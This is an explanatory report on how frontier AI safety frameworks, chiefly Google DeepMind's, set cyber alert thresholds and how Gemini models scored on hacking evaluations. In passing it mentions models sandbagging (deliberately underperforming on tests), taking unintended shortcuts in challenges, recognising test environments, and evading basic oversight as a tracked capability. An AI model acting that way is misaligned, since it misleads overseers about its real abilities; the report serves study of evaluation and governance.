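# Early-warning and alert thresholds for cyber capability in frontier AI safety frameworks

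## What is an early warning for cyber capability, and why would a developer want one?

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and respond to the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first framework in September of that year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

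The developers of the Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models each have such a document: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). All three cover several dangers, including biological weapons and AI systems that speed up AI research. OpenAI and Google also include cyberattacks in theirs. The table of thresholds in Anthropic's policy has no row for cyber, and the company covers cyber offence in a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with SB 53 and other regulation.

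Each framework relies on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for example by automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. Google has one cyber threshold, Cyber Uplift Level 1, which a model reaches when it helps attackers enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale".

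Developers could instead base their thresholds on the amount of computation used to train a model, or on a direct estimate of risk. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three companies belong, compares these options with capability thresholds. Computation is easy to measure, but more of it does not always bring more risk. Developers would most like to estimate risk directly, but nobody can yet do so reliably. Capability is a better guide to risk than computation is, and it is easier to assess than risk itself, which helps explain why most frameworks use it. Capability thresholds can be vague, however. Several companies refer to "significant" or "meaningful" help to attackers without defining the word, so somebody has to judge whether a set of test results meets that description.

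### Why not test for the threshold alone?

One reason a developer might want an early warning is that checking a model properly against the capability threshold itself takes a long time. The threshold describes attacks on real, defended systems, which a company cannot lawfully stage, so its staff must piece the answer together from expert testing and outside studies. Anthropic (2026) gives an example on its policy page, in an October 2024 review of the first year under its rules. The company had promised new evaluations every three months but finished the latest round three days late, because its teams were still refining their elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance. Some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushing, which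 probably improved the assessments but doubled the time between them.

Models can become more capable between rounds of testing. OpenAI said it built more automated tests because advances in reasoning let it improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. An unchanged model can also become more capable after a test if somebody finds better tools or prompts for it, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from a Washington think tank, cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. At that rate, it could double at least once in a six-month interval between tests.

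Safeguards also take months to put in place. A developer whose model has dangerous cyber skills may need to train it to refuse certain requests, filter what users ask and what the model answers, verify the identity of security professionals who need fuller access, and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. For a model that reaches its cyber threshold, Google recommends a level of security that may include dedicated insider-risk teams, background checks and round-the-clock incident response. In October 2024, Anthropic described a four-layer system of safeguards that its teams were still building for more advanced models.

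These delays add up. Suppose a developer assesses its models every six months and needs four months to build safeguards. A model that passes the threshold one month after an assessment goes unnoticed for five months and lacks the needed safeguards for nine. An early warning lets the developer start building them sooner. The developer picks a level of ability below the threshold, watches for it with tests that need few enough resources to run often, and treats the gap between the two levels as a safety buffer.

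### From routine check to safeguards

The companies use different vocabularies, but the general procedure is a chain of five links: routine check, warning signal, fuller assessment, decision, safeguards.

A routine check is a quick test that staff run whenever a model has changed enough to matter. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample text for developers to adapt, proposes light and possibly automated tests at several points, including each time effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) doubles, after each phase of later training, and before the model gets new tools. Most checks should turn up nothing. If one does find something, that result is the warning signal, whether it is a score above a level the developer fixed in advance or just an expert's opinion that the model has become surprisingly good.

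The signal triggers a fuller assessment, in which specialists examine how close the model is to the capability threshold. Someone with authority then decides whether the model has crossed it. At OpenAI, a committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. The company's leadership makes the final decision on the group's recommendations. If the model has crossed the threshold, the safeguards must be in place before release. For a model at the Critical level, OpenAI also requires them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

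The process can end early. If Google's experts conclude that a model is still far from the threshold and its risks remain acceptable, their response may include moving the warning level. The steps can also overlap. OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for the formal finding. In 2026, while still testing its forthcoming Astra model, OpenAI announced that preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. Developers often cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, and they usually treat it as though it had, because acting late could do far more damage than acting needlessly.

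### The tests, from cheap to costly

The easiest test to run is a set of multiple-choice questions. For example, a model might have to identify the flaw that lets an attacker insert database commands through a website's login form. A program can mark thousands of answers and rerun the test on the next model. But naming a flaw is much easier than exploiting it, so a model's high score alone is weak evidence that it can carry out an attack.

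In a capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, the model gets a command line, some hacking tools and a deliberately vulnerable target, such as a small web server. It must break in and read a secret string from a file. The string proves that the attack worked, so a program can still do the marking. The Frontier Model Forum points out several weaknesses in these tests. The model knows exactly what it is looking for, which a real intruder often does not. Solutions to public challenges may also have been in its training data. Finally, developers equip their models differently, so scores are hard to compare between companies.

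Cyber ranges are larger tests than CTFs. The model attacks a simulated network, perhaps that of an imitation company, where it starts with control of a receptionist's computer and has to reach the payroll database. To do this it must map the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and recover from its mistakes. A range therefore tests planning over many steps, which a single CTF barely does. Many ranges have no defenders, however, so a model that succeeds in one might be caught within minutes on a real network.

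In expert red-teaming, a person directs the testing. A security specialist might spend a week trying to get the model to produce a working attack on a current web browser, correcting its mistakes and following up anything odd. This can reveal abilities that no one thought to write a test for, but it is slow and hard to repeat, and the result depends on who does it. Some developers also run controlled trials, in which one group attempts security tasks with the model and another attempts the same tasks with a search engine or other ordinary tools. These trials come closest to measuring "uplift", the extra help that several of the thresholds describe.

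Question sets and CTFs suit routine checks because they run automatically, while red-teaming and trials are mostly part of the fuller assessment. The division is not strict, since Google lets its warning level draw on expert judgement as well as test results. The Frontier Model Forum considers a single evaluation unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, and says it is still unclear which combination of evidence would.

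### What a low score can prove and a high score cannot

An early-warning test screens models for a dangerous ability. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable, explains the reasoning most plainly. Testers look for a task that seems to be a prerequisite for the ability, so that a model unable to do the task very likely lacks the ability. If the model fails the task even after serious effort to help it, testers can rule out the danger and stop testing for it.

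In an invented example, a developer worries about a model that could break into a well-defended hospital network unaided. Its experts reason that any such model must at least be able to exploit a known flaw on one unprotected machine, so they write twenty tasks of that kind and set the warning level at ten solved. Model A solves one, so it almost certainly cannot break into the hospital network, and the developer doesn't need to spend weeks checking. Model B solves eighteen. It may be dangerous, or it may handle single machines well but fail when there are two or more. The developer needs a fuller assessment to find out which.

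Suppose the developer screens 100 model versions over several years, and 5 of them have the dangerous ability. The screen flags all 5, along with 20 harmless versions that are good at the easy tasks. The 75 versions it doesn't flag are all harmless, so the screen works well even though four out of five of its alarms are false. CSIS makes the same point about skills in general, arguing that an impressive skill becomes dangerous only when it weakens an obstacle between a particular attacker and a particular harm.

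A model's failure on these tasks is reassuring only under two assumptions. The first is that the tasks are necessary for the attack. If the model could get into the hospital by tricking an employee into giving up a password, its failure on the twenty machine tasks would prove much less. The second is that the failure reflects a lack of ability. A model may instead score badly because it refused to take part, because the testers gave it poor tools, or because it deliberately held back, which is known as sandbagging. OpenAI therefore runs these tests on versions of its models that almost never refuse, with the best tools available. METR's standard is the effort that a malicious person with full access to the model might make, including retraining it for the task.

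### Schedule, warning level, threshold

Three different things in these frameworks can "trigger" something, and companies and journalists call more than one of them a threshold.

| | Question it answers | Typical form | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing schedule | Is it time to test again? | A date or an amount of change in the model. METR's template has a new round at four times the effective compute, and at least every six months | A test |
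| Warning level | Do the results call for a closer look? | A score or an expert judgement, such as Google's alert threshold or OpenAI's indicator threshold | A fuller assessment |
| Capability threshold | Could the model contribute to severe harm without safeguards? | A description of real-world ability, such as Cyber Uplift Level 1, High or Critical | Safeguards |

A model may be due for testing because it used four times the computation, but that isn't evidence that it can hack. Similarly, passing a warning level doesn't by itself mean that a model has reached the capability threshold. Warning levels also differ in how early they are. Google sets its alert threshold "marginally earlier" than the capability threshold, to signal that a model may reach the capability threshold in the foreseeable future. OpenAI's indicator thresholds ("indicative thresholds" in the 2025 text) signal that a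 model may already have reached the capability threshold, which leaves less time to prepare unless staff act while scores are still rising.

Google DeepMind's framework relies most on the alert threshold, because reaching it triggers expert analysis and a response plan before anyone has found that the model reached the capability threshold. OpenAI's framework relies most on its capability thresholds, High and Critical, and uses automated scores to judge whether a model may have reached one. Anthropic's current policy relies mainly on a schedule, with a Risk Report every three to six months and a separate analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model.

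## How does Google DeepMind's alert threshold work, and how has it been rewritten?

Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and has revised it three times since. The current rules are in *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). Under these rules, Google uses a quicker check to decide which versions of its models need a full test.

### Which models get a full test

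Google calls the full test a critical capability assessment. Staff carry one out before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company. They may skip it for a small, low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. The governance body in charge must first decide that the release would be acceptable even if the model had reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL), Google's term for a capability threshold.

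Developers usually keep training a model after its first release. After a round of this training, Google typically carries out a material capability change assessment. Staff compare the new version with the last fully tested one, considering where the model came from, its size, whether it handles images or sound as well as text, and its scores on general benchmarks.

Google needs to run a new full test only if the model has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google believes that the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. If, for example, extra training raises a model's score on a coding benchmark from 60 to 75 per cent, that is probably a material improvement, so Google has to ask whether the model might have reached the cyber CCL. Staff may try to answer this with lightweight versions of the early-warning evaluations,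 perhaps by running some automated hacking challenges without the weeks of expert testing. If the results confirm that the model is still below the CCL, Google can release it based on the older assessment.

Google DeepMind has relied on older assessments in this way. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (December 2025) refers to the results for Gemini 3 Pro, a more capable model. The card for *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (September 2026) refers to the evaluation of its predecessor, Gemini 3.7 Flash.

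The quick check could miss an improvement in cyber capability. General benchmarks measure skills such as reasoning and coding, and a model could get much better at writing exploits without scoring much higher on them. Staff may still notice, because they know what went into the training run. But the lightweight cyber tests are optional, so a new version could pass the check without anyone having tested its hacking ability.

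### Where Google sets the alert threshold

A full assessment consists mainly of early-warning evaluations. Google's staff start from threat models, which describe how an attacker might use a model to cause severe harm, and design tests for the abilities those attacks would need. They try to give the model suitable scaffolding (software that lets it run commands or use other tools) and enough computing power to work on each problem for a long time. Google wants to know what the model could do in the similar systems that outsiders will probably build around it after its release.

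Google regards these evaluations as the most direct evidence of whether a model has reached a CCL. It also considers tests by outside organisations, what it learns from monitoring released models, and information that does not depend on any one model.

The alert threshold is the point at which this evidence should cause concern. In its glossary, Google defines alert thresholds as thresholds "which we set marginally earlier than our CCLs". Google says that, given "the speed of capability progress", crossing one "indicates a CCL may be reached in the foreseeable future". It sets them in case a model reaches a CCL "before the next critical capability assessment cycle".

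This definition is based on time. Google wants the alert to come early enough that no model goes from below the alert threshold to above the CCL between two assessments. The gap needed between the alert threshold and the CCL depends on how fast models improve and how often Google tests them. Google gives no figure for the gap, but "marginally" suggests that it is small.

Google may base an alert threshold on expert assessments and other sources of information as well as test scores. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (August 2026) gives an example from outside cyber. Google decided that the model had reached the alert threshold for the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) CCL after some of the experts testing it for help with such weapons got accurate and usable information at every stage of two attack scenarios. Average scores in the expert tests were modest,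 so a rule based on the average alone might have missed this. The disadvantage of relying on judgement is that outsiders cannot check it, whereas with a rule such as "twelve of these twenty challenges", anyone with the results could see whether a model had reached the threshold.

### What happens after an alert

When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google commits to assessing how close the model is to the CCL and analysing the risk, with help from internal and external experts "as needed". Google then draws up a response plan. Most plans centre on safeguards against theft of the model's weights and misuse of the released model.

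According to the glossary, a response plan is meant "to prepare for future models reaching a CCL", so an alert concerns future models as much as the one that triggered it. The glossary also ties the plan to reaching "a new alert threshold", which may mean that Google writes one plan when a model first crosses a given threshold and doesn't write another for each later model that crosses it.

Google can still release a model that is above the alert threshold. If the assessment finds that the model has not reached a CCL, Google treats its risk as acceptable for further development and deployment. Once a model reaches a CCL, a governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before any general release, and staff must provide a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk far enough. Google says it also adds safeguards before a model reaches a CCL where appropriate,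 and it decides which ones in the response plan.

### Can Google move the threshold?

If models are improving so fast that the safety buffer no longer looks adequate, Google may run its early-warning evaluations more often or adjust the alert thresholds. It would presumably lower the thresholds in that case, so that the warning comes sooner.

Google can also change the threshold after an alert. If it finds that the model's risks remain acceptable and that its capabilities are still "distant" from the CCL, the response plan may include updating the alert threshold so that the buffer "remains appropriate". Google would presumably raise the threshold in this case, because the model set off the alert too early. Google does not define "distant", limit how far or how often it can move a threshold, or promise to announce a change.

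A warning level doesn't bind a company much if the company can raise it. For example, a company might set its alert threshold at ten solved tasks out of twenty. If a model solves twelve and experts judge it still distant from the CCL, the company could raise the threshold to fifteen. If the next model solves sixteen, the company could raise it again to eighteen. Each decision might be reasonable on its own, but after two alerts the company would have added no safeguards and would have less room left for a warning. The people who judge whether a model is still distant from the CCL also work for the company that wants to release it.

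*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of GovAI, welcomes the update overall but objects that Google still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability. Google does not specify when it will bring in external experts, what information they will receive, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree. These gaps matter more when the same internal process can also change the warning level.

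There is still a good case for recalibration. When Google first sets an alert threshold, its staff have to guess which results will appear shortly before a model becomes dangerous. They can check that guess when the first model crosses the threshold. If that model is far from the CCL, most of its successors will cross the threshold too, and an unchanged threshold will keep producing alerts that carry no new information. Experts would then spend their time on repeated false alarms or stop taking them seriously.

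The danger level also shifts. As the Frontier Model Forum points out, people keep discovering new vulnerabilities and patching old ones, so an ability that is advanced today may become common. A threshold based on the networks of 2025 could be too strict or too lax for those of 2027.

It seems right that Google can move the threshold, but not that it can do so without telling anyone. If it published the old level, the new level and the evidence that the model was far from the CCL, outsiders could tell whether it was correcting the threshold or gradually weakening it. By definition, an alert threshold has to come before the CCL, which limits how far Google can move it. But Google can also rewrite its CCLs, and has done so twice for cyber.

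### From fixed intervals to judgement

Google DeepMind's warning rule was most precise in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024. Each set of early-warning evaluations had a "pass" condition (Google did not yet use the term "alert threshold"). A model that passed might reach a CCL before the next round of tests. Google aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning (later training that adapts a model). It roughly estimated that six times the effective compute corresponded to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

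A footnote defined the safety buffer. Google would choose tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the CCL. The buffer was as long as the interval between tests, so if a model did not pass in one round, Google could expect it to stay below the CCL until the next.

In the same version, Google said that if a model passed the early-warning evaluations before suitable safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or introduce other measures, such as more precise tests, to make sure that no model reached a CCL unprotected. Google therefore committed to act on such an alert, but not necessarily by pausing.

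Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (February 2025) introduced the term "alert threshold" and dropped both intervals. Google now intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might show an exceptional jump in capability. The framework also added the clause that lets Google test more often or adjust the threshold, so the size of the buffer was no longer fixed.

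Version 2.0 weakened the commitment to pause. If the available safeguards were not sufficient for a flagged model, the response plan "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold. But Google became more specific about who was responsible. Bodies such as its AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council would review and approve the response plan whenever a model reached an alert threshold.

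Seven months later, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) dropped both the clause about pausing after an alert and the names of the bodies that approve response plans. It also replaced "regularly" with a more definite schedule. Google would assess each new frontier model for its first external release, and assess later versions if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Testing tied to a release is easier to check than a promise of regular testing. But a model that Google keeps for its own use has no external release to trigger an assessment, although Google says that it carries out parts of its assessment throughout development.

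Version 3.1, from April 2026, changed the rule again. In version 3.0, only the alert thresholds for AI research and development could rest on something other than evaluation scores, namely Google's own record of how much AI was speeding up its research. Version 3.1 allows other evidence for all CCLs, including the cyber one. Google also added the second condition for retesting a model. Under version 3.0, a material improvement in performance was enough to require another assessment, but now Google must also believe that the improvement could undermine its case that the risks are acceptable.

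Google also changed the clause about models that are still distant from a CCL. In versions 2.0 and 3.0, the example response was to adopt additional capability assessments to show when stronger safeguards became necessary. In version 3.1, it is to update the alert threshold. Google can still do more testing after a false alarm, since the list of possible responses is open-ended, but it no longer gives this as an example.

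Some changes made the framework stricter. Since version 3.0, Google has listed conditions that a model at a CCL must meet before its risk counts as acceptable. Even continued development of a model at the cyber CCL depends on Google judging the security of its weights adequate. Version 3.0 introduced these conditions with "for example", and version 3.1 dropped those words, which makes the list firmer. Part of what Google removed from the warning stage still applies at the CCL, but this is less useful for an early warning, which is meant to prompt action before a model reaches the CCL.

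In 2024, Google was also exploring policies for alerting relevant bodies when a model met an evaluation threshold, but it has since left this idea out. Since version 2.0, it has aimed to inform governments only if a model has reached a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. An alert alone does not meet that test, although Google reports some alerts in its model cards.

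### What happened to the cyber CCLs

Google sets the alert threshold relative to the CCL, so a change to the CCL can move the threshold even if the tests stay the same. The recommended security levels below use a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, on which higher numbers mean protection against more capable thieves.

| Version | What a model must be able to do | Comparison | Security level |
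|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Autonomy level 1: fully automate opportunistic attacks on weakly defended organisations. Enablement level 1: let an amateur carry out sophisticated and severe attacks | None given | None assigned |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Autonomy level 1: drastically reduce the cost of complete attacks on weakly defended organisations. Uplift level 1: make high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper | AI tools of 2024 (for uplift) | 2 |
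| 3.0 (September 2025) | Uplift level 1: help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI | 2 |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Same as 3.0 | No generative AI | 2+ |

Version 2.0 moved the emphasis from amateurs to fairly well-resourced attackers, who might use a model to attack important businesses or infrastructure at lower cost. It also set the only numerical standard in any version, a tenfold reduction in cost. That is hard to measure, but a tester can at least compare what an attack costs with and without the new model.

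Seven months later, in version 3.0, Google dropped the autonomy CCL and the tenfold figure. In the announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that Google had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that deserve the most rigorous governance and safeguards, but they gave no separate reason for dropping the autonomy CCL. Google had noted in version 2.0 that people with limited expertise could already attack weakly defended organisations, so it may have concluded that automating such attacks would not by itself cause severe harm.

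It is hard to tell whether the new definition makes the CCL easier or harder to reach. Its comparison with a world without generative AI makes the CCL easier to reach, because it counts all the help a model gives, including help older models could already provide. Its requirement of additional harm at severe scale makes the CCL harder to reach. A model that could cheaply break into thousands of small businesses with poor security would probably have reached the autonomy CCL in version 2.0. Under the current definition, it reaches the cyber CCL only if the attacks count as high-impact and the extra expected harm is severe. Google does not state how much harm counts as severe.

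### Tracked Capability Levels are a different kind of threshold

Google introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) in version 3.1. A TCL is the level at which a model could cause significant but not severe harm without safeguards. TCLs are easy to confuse with alert thresholds because both come before a CCL. In the April 2026 update to their announcement, Flynn and colleagues describe TCLs as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner.

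*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* distinguishes a TCL, which is a capability threshold in its own right, from an alert threshold, which is an early warning that a CCL may be near. When a model reaches a TCL, Google must assess the risk it poses now and apply proportionate safeguards, even if no later model ever reaches the CCL.

A model can also cross an alert threshold without reaching a TCL. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the alert threshold for the CBRN CCL but not the CBRN TCL. This may be because an alert requires only some evidence that a model might be close to the CCL, while a TCL requires a finding that the model could cause significant harm. The result would be harder to explain if all three levels were on a single scale, with the alert threshold just below the CCL and the TCL below both.

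Google has set two TCLs, one for CBRN weapons and one for a model's ability to understand its situation and evade basic oversight. It has none for cyber, though it says it may add more TCLs. A model that made significant but not severe cyberattacks easier would therefore not trigger a TCL's risk assessment and safeguards. Google might still respond if the model crossed the cyber alert threshold, but only to prepare for a more dangerous model.

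Version 3.1 seems to be the latest. It is the last of the four versions on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page, and the August 2026 card for Gemini 3.7 Flash describes the April framework as the latest. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, has both a CCL and a TCL assessment for CBRN but only a CCL assessment for cyber, which matches the structure of version 3.1. In version 3.0, Google promised to update the framework at least once a year, but it now promises only to review it that often. The next review is due by April 2027 and may not lead to a new version.

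## What happened when Gemini models crossed the alert threshold?

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google's cyber alert threshold in 2025. By October 2026, Google could no longer rule out that a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, had reached the cyber critical capability level (CCL) itself. In between, Google tracked its models mainly with its "key skills" benchmark, a set of hacking challenges, and later with a harder set.

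### What the key skills benchmark measures

The benchmark comes from *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers. To make the tests reflect how real attacks proceed, they began with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. From these and records of past incidents, they chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks that exploit zero-days. They divided each attack into stages, from scouting the target to stealing its data, and looked for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, labour or expertise. A model that greatly reduces what a bottleneck requires could let more people carry out the whole attack, but speeding up a stage that was already easy changes little.

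Rodriguez and colleagues then worked with outside organisations to write 50 new CTF challenges aimed at these bottlenecks. They used no public challenges. Two are trivial, 8 easy, 28 medium and 12 hard. An easy challenge involves a common flaw that is not well hidden. A hard one requires several different insights and can be difficult even for experienced professionals.

The challenges cover four skill areas: reconnaissance (finding out about the target), tool development (writing software for the attack), tool use, and operational security (staying hidden during and after the attack). According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model works inside software that prompts it to plan and lets it run commands and scripts. It gets 10 to 200 attempts at each challenge, and Google counts the challenge as solved if the model captures the flag at least once. Cybersecurity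 experts then review the results and decide whether the model has reached the CCL.

Counting a challenge as solved after a single success makes the test very sensitive. A model that succeeds in only 2 per cent of its attempts has an 18 per cent chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts, a 78 per cent chance in 75 attempts and a 98 per cent chance in 200. This sensitivity suits an early warning, because attackers can also try again, and a model may routinely do in a few months what it rarely manages today. But testers can learn little from the score about how reliable the model is, which matters to a real intruder because every failed attempt may alert the network's defenders.

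### From no hard challenges to eleven

Rodriguez and colleagues first tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on the benchmark. The model solved 12 of the 50 challenges but none of the hard ones, and succeeded in 16 per cent of its 1,270 attempts. They concluded that it could neither carry out a complete attack nor help significantly with a high-impact one.

The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges. Google found that 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold but not the CCL. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12.

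| Model | Test | Solved | Google's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, experimental (early 2025) | Hard key skills challenges | 0 of 12 | Too weak for real operations |
| Gemini 2.5 models (2025) | Hard key skills challenges | 6 of 12 | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Hard key skills challenges | 11 of 12 | Alert threshold reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | End-to-end attacks | 0 of 13 | CCL not reached |
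| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | End-to-end attacks | 12 of 12 (previous generation: 5) | Could not rule out the CCL |

Google does not give the score that triggers the alert. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved no hard challenges and the 2.5 models solved six, so if the alert depended on this score alone, the threshold in 2025 was presumably between one and six.

Better testing may explain part of the jump from six to eleven. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro more steps per attempt than older models and extra tools, including web search and a way to read long files. It also mentions larger attempt budgets, although by its own figures Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each challenge and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100. Google says it would rather measure its newest models accurately than keep the test the same for every model. This is the right priority for a warning system, but it means we don't know how many of the five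 extra challenges Gemini 2.5 Pro would have solved with the same tools.

### How Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro

Gemini 3 Pro is the best-documented case of a Gemini model that set off the cyber alert and then went through a fuller assessment. As part of that assessment, Google checked the score and found that in two of the eleven challenges it solved, the model had used a shortcut the designers had not intended. A program that only looks for the flag would count these as ordinary successes. Experts read the transcripts and concluded that the shortcuts had made the challenges only slightly easier, and that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way. Google therefore counted them, which is also the safer way to treat doubtful successes in an early-warning test. Without them, the score would have been nine, still well above the six that had been enough for an alert.

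Each key skills challenge tests a single task, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. Google had expected these to become too easy for models, so it had developed a harder set, called v2, with the same outside partner. Each v2 challenge simulates a whole attack, in which a model might have to scout a network, break into a machine, map the systems behind it and then break into another. The set covers all seven kinds of attack from the 2025 paper and is closer to a cyber range than to an ordinary CTF. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 challenges. Google called the results preliminary but treated them as confirmation that the model was below the CCL.

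The score of zero is strong evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not carry out such attacks alone. A model that got through each stage of a four-stage attack half the time would complete about 6 per cent of its attempts. With ten attempts at each challenge, the fewest that Google uses, it would probably solve about six of the 13. Gemini 3 Pro solved none, so most of the challenges probably contained at least one stage that it nearly always failed.

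But the zero is weaker evidence about how much the model helps attackers, which is what the CCL covers. A model that always completed three stages and never the fourth would score zero, yet it could save a great deal of work for a criminal who could do the fourth. Google's report does not give the number of stages Gemini 3 Pro completed. Google had dropped its separate CCL for autonomous attacks two months earlier, but relied on a test of autonomy to decide whether the model had reached the uplift CCL.

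Google did have some evidence about uplift. For its threat models, it had studied more than ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. Experts estimated what each stage of an attack had cost and how much of that stage AI could foreseeably automate, and Google used these estimates to interpret the test results. The report omits the estimates, so readers cannot follow the reasoning from test scores to expected harm.

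Google also ran automated checks for sandbagging in every risk area and found no examples. It searched transcripts by hand only in its tests of AI research and of misalignment (the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend). Those transcripts included cases in which Gemini 3 Pro recognised that it was in an artificial environment. There is no sign that the model held back in the cyber tests, but a manual search would have been most useful there because Google's conclusion depended so heavily on the model's failure.

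In the same report, Google dropped the other cyber tests from its earlier model cards because, it said, they added little to the key skills benchmark. That was probably a sensible use of testers' time, but it made Google more dependent on one family of tests. Gemini 3 Pro had almost reached the top score on the older half of that family, a problem other developers have also had.

### From Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon

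Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an entry in an archive of company policies, the model had stronger cyber capabilities than its predecessor. It reached the alert threshold but not the CCL, and Google kept its mitigations active. By then, Google's leading models normally reached the alert threshold. Reaching it did not show whether a model was slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro or just short of the CCL.

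The end-to-end attacks were therefore the more informative test. According to Google's October 2026 safety report, Gemini 4 Argon solved all 12 end-to-end scenarios, while the previous generation solved five. Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the cyber CCL.

The earlier set had 13 challenges, and Google hasn't explained the change to 12. It may have removed a faulty challenge, merged two or replaced the set. The change hardly affects the main finding, since a model that solves all 12 challenges is far more capable than one that solves none of 13, but it does make the pace of improvement harder to judge. Capability probably rose in steps during 2026 if the model that solved five was a later member of the Gemini 3 series. If it was Gemini 3 Pro with better tools, the score of zero in November 2025 was partly due to testing that failed to bring out what the model could already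 do.

Google described its finding about Argon with its standard designation, "cannot rule out being at the CCL". Google gives a model this designation, and applies mitigations accordingly, when the evidence and threat models do not rule out that the model has reached a CCL. The judgement includes a safety margin for uncertainty, such as the limits of Google's tests. The designation is weaker than a finding that the model has reached the CCL, and Google can reverse it. In 2025, for example, Google initially could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CCL for CBRN weapons, but decided after further analysis that it had not.

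The phrase suits Argon's results. The main evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was below the CCL was its failure in the end-to-end attacks. Argon's perfect score removed that evidence, but it did not prove that Argon was at the CCL. The attacks took place on simulated systems, and the CCL requires additional expected harm at severe scale, which a CTF cannot measure directly. A perfect score also doesn't show how much harder an attack Argon could complete.

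### The safety case and the staged release

Google's framework requires a safety case before the general release of a model that has reached a CCL. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out one type of safety case, a cyber inability argument, in which the developer tries to show that a model is not capable enough at cyberattacks to pose an unacceptable risk. Google reasoned similarly about Gemini 3 Pro. Google could not reason this way about Argon because it could no longer show that the model was below the CCL, so any case for releasing Argon widely had to rest on safeguards.

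Google had described the safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro in general terms, without giving test results. Its report on Argon includes evaluations of the safeguards themselves, with separate sections on cyber. These include evaluations of coverage, which presumably means how many types of harmful request the safeguards catch, and of robustness against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around them. The report also covers monitoring after launch, action against the accounts of people who misuse the model, and special access for trusted users.

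Google introduced the model on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026). The next day, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google was initially giving it to a select group of trusted cyber defenders, without cyber guardrails, through its Fairwind Program. Developers, businesses and consumers get it later, according to Zorz (2026) in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*.

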